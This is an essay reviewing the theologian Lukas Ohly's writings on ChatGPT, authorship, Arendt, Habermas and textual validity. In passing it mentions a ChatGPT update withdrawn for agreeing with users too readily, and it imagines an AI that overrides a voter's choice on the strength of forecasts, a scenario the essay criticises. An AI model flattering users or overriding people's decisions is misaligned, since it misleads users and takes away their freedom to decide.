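Since 2023, Ohly has worked on the question of who authored a text when a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generated it. From April to December of that year, he and Gerhard Schreiber of the Technical University of Darmstadt led a project on AI text generators in ZEVEDI, a network for responsible digitalisation in the state of Hesse. ZEVEDI's project page, *Discourses of disruptive digital technologies using the example of AI text generators*, lists Hermann-Josef Große Kracht as a third principal investigator.

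The project held a conference in Darmstadt that August. In the call for papers, ZEVEDI's *KI* (2023), the organisers were less interested in what ChatGPT and its rivals can do than in what a text is, if people are willing to say that an AI has generated one. Schreiber and Ohly (2024) then collected 31 chapters by scholars from many fields in *KI:Text*, on subjects including chatbots as novelists, machine-written scripture, medicine and Latin. In his own chapter, Ohly approaches the question as a phenomenologist, by asking what texts appear as.

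### Can it, and should it?

Ohly's book *Ethik für ChatGPT* followed in July 2024. Its 26 chapters cover human activities, from reading and writing to lying, deciding, love, ritual and faith. For each, he discusses the activity itself, then asks whether AI can do it and whether it should be able to. He often answers no to the first question, holding that AI can't read, understand or communicate. He argues that even the word "writing" changes meaning when people use language models for it.

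He still needs the second question, because people can hand an activity over to a machine that can't perform it. If a university let chatbots sit its exams and other chatbots mark them, no person would have examined another. Ohly fears that people who compete with machines over texts will damage their own ability to communicate and make moral judgments.

The chapters on working, making and acting take up a distinction from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. Labour, such as cooking a meal, keeps people alive, and they use up its results. Making produces something durable, such as a table. Action takes place directly between people, above all through speech, and starts something new.

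In a 2023 essay on creation and the limits of digital making, Ohly used Arendt to criticise a culture that puts decision before thinking. *Der Tragödie erster Teil?* (Kutz 2024), a review of the volume that contains the essay, discusses his example of the digital Lord's Supper, in which people celebrate communion online. A church that justifies the practice by deciding that it counts is reasoning in a circle. A synod that votes on communion needs a reason that it had before the vote. The warning applies only to churches that have no such reason, and some churches have argued at length about whether people in front of separate screens are present to one another.

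In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, Ohly (2024) examines whether language models can act and whether they should. He first addresses a problem in Arendt, who says that people act without material things between them. Speech needs sound waves, so on a strict reading nobody could act by speaking. Ohly answers that action and making can both describe the same situation. Members of parliament act when they negotiate how to distribute tax money, whereas the tax office that then transfers it does not. A self-checkout can handle a payment as well as a cashier can, but with a cashier the customer also meets another free person, and each recognises the other as free.

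Ohly gives several reasons why AI can't act:

1. Action involves sharing opinions, and a language model can't share one. In his experience ChatGPT sums up opposing positions and endorses neither. Delphi, a model that does take sides, calculates its verdict instead of negotiating it.
2. Action begins something new, whereas everything a model generates is an effect of its training data and its program.
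3. People who act show themselves to be different from one another. A language model that thousands of people use develops a different profile with each of them, so Ohly says it differs from itself and not from others.

The first reason depends partly on how ChatGPT behaves in conversation, which a company can change. One objection to the second is that human opinions have causes too. Ohly answers that a person's earlier assumptions don't determine whom she will agree with, but a determinist would deny this. The third reason is better because it identifies a real difference between a chatbot and a citizen. It resembles the point about the robots that all receive the same grip overnight. Ohly extends it to conversations between machines. A model processes its own output and another model's in the same way, so he thinks only human observers see two parties there.

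In answering "should", he wants to stop people from giving up the place where they act, since nobody needs to forbid what is impossible. He imagines an AI that predicts a voter will have turned against her representatives in eight months and therefore doesn't let her vote for them today. Even if the forecast is right, this destroys her political freedom, which consists in people letting one another decide, with the risk of regret. In another of his examples, an authority uses ChatGPT both to reject applications and to process the appeals, which leaves the citizen with nobody to talk to.

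This part of the argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on the first part. A wise human official who cancelled elections because of accurate forecasts would wrong the voters just as much. *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language* (2024), which also draws on Arendt, describes a danger in people themselves, the loss of political skills. Ohly proposes measuring every digital form of debate against face-to-face conversation, which is a demanding standard for a country of more than eighty million people. He also recommends restraint about collective political decisions on social networks.

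### A question about housing benefit

Ohly's 2026 chapter *ChatGPT, der „Tod des Autors“ und die Geltung von Texten* explains validity (Geltung), the standing a statement has when people jointly accept that it holds. His example is a student who wants to know whether he can get housing benefit or must first apply for BAföG, the German state's financial aid for students. The student can ask someone who knows, search the internet, or ask a language model.

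At best, all three sources give the student the same correct answer and point to the same regulation, whose wording he can check. Validity comes from this chain of references, which other people can also follow, and nobody can create it just by saying something. "ChatGPT says so" doesn't justify an answer, just as an adviser couldn't justify one by saying "my neurons made me think so", even though the adviser's neurons certainly helped produce it.

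Ohly also gives the example of a word puzzle in which a player shuffles words into a grammatical sentence that happens to read that students may apply for housing benefit regardless of BAföG. The sentence is valid as a move in the game, but the player learns nothing about the law from it. In fact, the law generally excludes students from housing benefit if they live alone and qualify for BAföG in principle.

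AI can therefore produce valid sentences, because the way a text came about never settles its validity. In the book, Ohly had already asked whether validity can arise *with* AI, a wording that allows for people checking the text.

Unlike the chatbot, the adviser makes a validity claim (Geltungsanspruch), a demand that others recognise a statement as holding. This draws the student into the shared task of finding the right answer. If he objects that the regulation applies only in some federal states, he makes a claim of his own and takes on part of the responsibility for that task. Even saying "I don't understand what you mean" has this effect. Ohly needs the shared responsibility to stop a regress, because others can always ask for a further reason, and a speaker who had to supply every reason alone would never finish.

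A language model also gives reasons, but according to Ohly it demands nothing from the student and takes no responsibility. It can't agree by staying silent, because it replies to every message. The student can end the conversation only by breaking it off, which doesn't make anything valid.

Here Ohly departs from Jürgen Habermas, whose discourse ethics derives moral obligations from what people commit themselves to when they argue. On Ohly's reading, Habermas makes the speaker responsible for backing up a claim with reasons, while the listeners at most recognise that the claim is justified. Ohly wants speaker and listeners to be responsible together. The contrast seems overdrawn, because Habermas counts a norm as valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in discourse, which gives listeners a substantial role. But Ohly's emphasis is useful for thinking about AI, because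 it shifts attention from the missing speaker to the readers.

### Reading what nobody meant

The "death of the author" in Ohly's title comes from the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued in the 1960s that readers decide what a text means. Ohly finds three reasons for this in Barthes. First, the author as a genius is a modern invention, and Ohly adds that anonymous editors compiled most of the biblical writings. Second, writers mix quotations more than they create. Ohly sharpens this into the claim that writers are themselves language models. Third, a novel doesn't intervene in events as a shout about a red traffic light does, so it doesn't depend on its author.

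Michel Foucault made this idea political. He treated "the author" as a device that publishers and other institutions use to limit what people can say. Anyone who wants to criticise Freud, for example, has to accept some of Freud's basic statements to count as writing about Freud. Foucault wanted readers to stop asking who is really speaking and to make new texts out of old ones. Ohly thinks Foucault would have welcomed text generators.

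Ohly argues that an AI company can keep its algorithms and data secret, so the power that Foucault found behind the author survives the author's death. People may then accept an output because it comes from the system, and accept the system because of its outputs. Foucault also hoped to escape the power that decides what is valid, by dissolving validity or leaving it to the future. Ohly replies that readers can't do without validity in the present.

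His reason is that validity befalls readers, as a Widerfahrnis (something that happens to a person). A reader who knows that a machine wrote a paragraph still can't help taking it to mean something. Even a coded message she can't decipher strikes her as meaningful, unless she sees the signs as mere decoration. Only this general demand to understand comes unbidden. She must still work out what the text claims, and she and others must check whether it is true.

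The result is a paradox. Readers feel a demand from a text although they know that nobody stands behind it. Each of them also knows that the others could reasonably shrug it off. They can examine the text together only if they trust one another to take it seriously, and Ohly compares four cases:

1. Two people read a text by a human author. One trusts the other, who suspects him of twisting the text for his own advantage. They reach no shared validity, even where their interpretations sound the same.
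2. People of different beliefs discuss a Bible passage, and each trusts the others to want to understand it. They needn't all be Christians or favour the same method. Validity can arise.
3. Students and their lecturer read an essay that an AI has generated. The essay asserts nothing, but some of them adopt its statements and the group tests them. Validity arises in the seminar, and the group then locates it in the text.
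4. Someone reads a text with a chatbot as a discussion partner. She can trust the chatbot as she trusts a dishwasher, but it can't trust her, so no validity arises.

The fourth case proves less about AI than Ohly suggests, because the problem is that the reader is alone. A person alone with a dictionary has no partner either, and two students who consult a chatbot together still have each other. But a reader alone with a chatbot may not notice that she is alone, which does support Ohly's worry.

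In Ohly's everyday example, a student emails her lecturer about an idea from a lecture and gets back a long-winded, vague reply. She starts to wonder whether they are discussing the same thing. The more machine-written text circulates, the harder it becomes to build the trust readers need. Ohly sees a task here for the churches, because they are communities of interpretation, and he warns them against using digital assistants for religious practice to save money. He closes by pointing out that the argument works without explicit theology. Readers may describe the befalling of validity in religious terms, but they need not.

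### Can anyone convince a chatbot?

Ohly bases his account of language models on the "stochastic parrot", a label Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability. On this account, a chatbot's reference to a regulation comes from its statistics, regardless of whether the regulation is in force. This fairly described ChatGPT at its release, but many chatbots in 2025 and 2026 can search the web, open the current regulation and link to it. The chain of references then leads outside the program, though Ohly can reply that somebody still has to follow the link.

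His claim that only the user or a program limit ends the exchange is also out of date. In August 2025 Anthropic enabled some of its Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. This doesn't undermine his main point, since ending a conversation doesn't mean agreeing to anything. Programs that write software come closer to agreement. They can revise their code until it passes a set of tests, then stop because it has met a standard outside the conversation.

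Whether anyone can convince a chatbot depends on what convincing means. A fair test would be whether it changes its answer when given good reasons but not when given bad ones. Suppose the student tells it that it has the rule on housing benefit wrong, and it looks up the law and corrects itself. It has responded to a good reason, but he hasn't convinced it if it would have changed its answer just as quickly for a student who merely insisted. Current models sometimes fail this test, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the model agreed with users too readily. But current models also often pass it, so Ohly's flat "cannot" is too strong as a claim about their behaviour.

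Ohly means more than behaviour, though. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues, in Habermas's terms, that chatbots adapt to what users type but don't reflect on themselves and use norms to redirect what they do. An adviser who has learned that she was wrong will tell the next student the right thing, whereas a chatbot may admit a mistake to one student and repeat it to another an hour later. This is a good reason to deny that the first student convinced it, but engineers can give a system a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, so critics who rely on this difference will have to keep checking whether it still exists.

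Ohly's point about responsibility is stronger, but it leaves out the people who deploy a chatbot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Ohly's terms, the chatbot raised no validity claim, but the airline arguably raised one by offering the chatbot's answers to customers. If a housing office put a chatbot on its website, the student could likewise hold the office responsible for the answer.

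### A proof from a machine

Mathematics is a harder case for Ohly's account. Suppose an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed for years to prove. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, certifies the result, and human experts then read and understand the proof.

Much of this fits Ohly's third case. The experts read a machine's text, take up its claims and test them, and the theorem gains a standing among mathematicians that a printout alone could not have given it. His account also explains why they try to understand a proof that Lean has already certified.

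But Ohly says that in such a case the readers create the validity and afterwards locate it in the text. With a proof this seems backwards. If one indispensable step were false, the proof would fail however much the experts trusted it. Ohly could reply that by validity he means a text's standing among people, not the correctness of a proof. That distinction is sensible, and he himself separates the demand to understand a text from the question of whether it is true. But then the third case helps explain how people come to accept a proof, and very little about what makes it a good one.

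Lean also weakens his claim that validity needs mutual trust. Two mathematicians who suspect each other of bad faith, as in his first case, can both run the checker and accept the result. They need to trust the checker, which on his account is the kind of trust people place in a dishwasher. People still have to interpret the formal statement in Lean to make sure it expresses the conjecture they care about. No checker exists for a Bible passage or a vague email, so readers of these texts depend on one another far more.

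### How other theologians place him

In his review article in *Ethik und Gesellschaft*, Tretter lists Ohly's books of 2019 and 2024 among the works of basic reflection on AI. Such works, he writes, supply the concepts and norms for examining particular uses, and some also work through examples. His review covers books on particular uses, mainly in health care and the military, so he leaves Ohly's books and the other foundational works for a separate article, *Theologische Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). This classification fits the sharp distinction Ohly himself draws between basic research in ethics and its application.

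Kutz summarises the 2023 essay without disputing it, but says of the volume as a whole that it isn't always clear what its authors mean by AI or big data. He would welcome an engineer's perspective in the next volume. That perspective would also have helped the 2026 chapter where Ohly describes what a chatbot can't do.

Tretter also urges theologians to keep up with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Ohly has continued to write about particular uses of AI, and the same issue of the journal contains his article on whether AI training games can make wars more humane. Agents will test his work on action more severely than chatbots did. If two agents negotiate a lease while the landlord and the tenant are asleep, Ohly would say that nobody has negotiated, but the landlord and the tenant may still have a contract.
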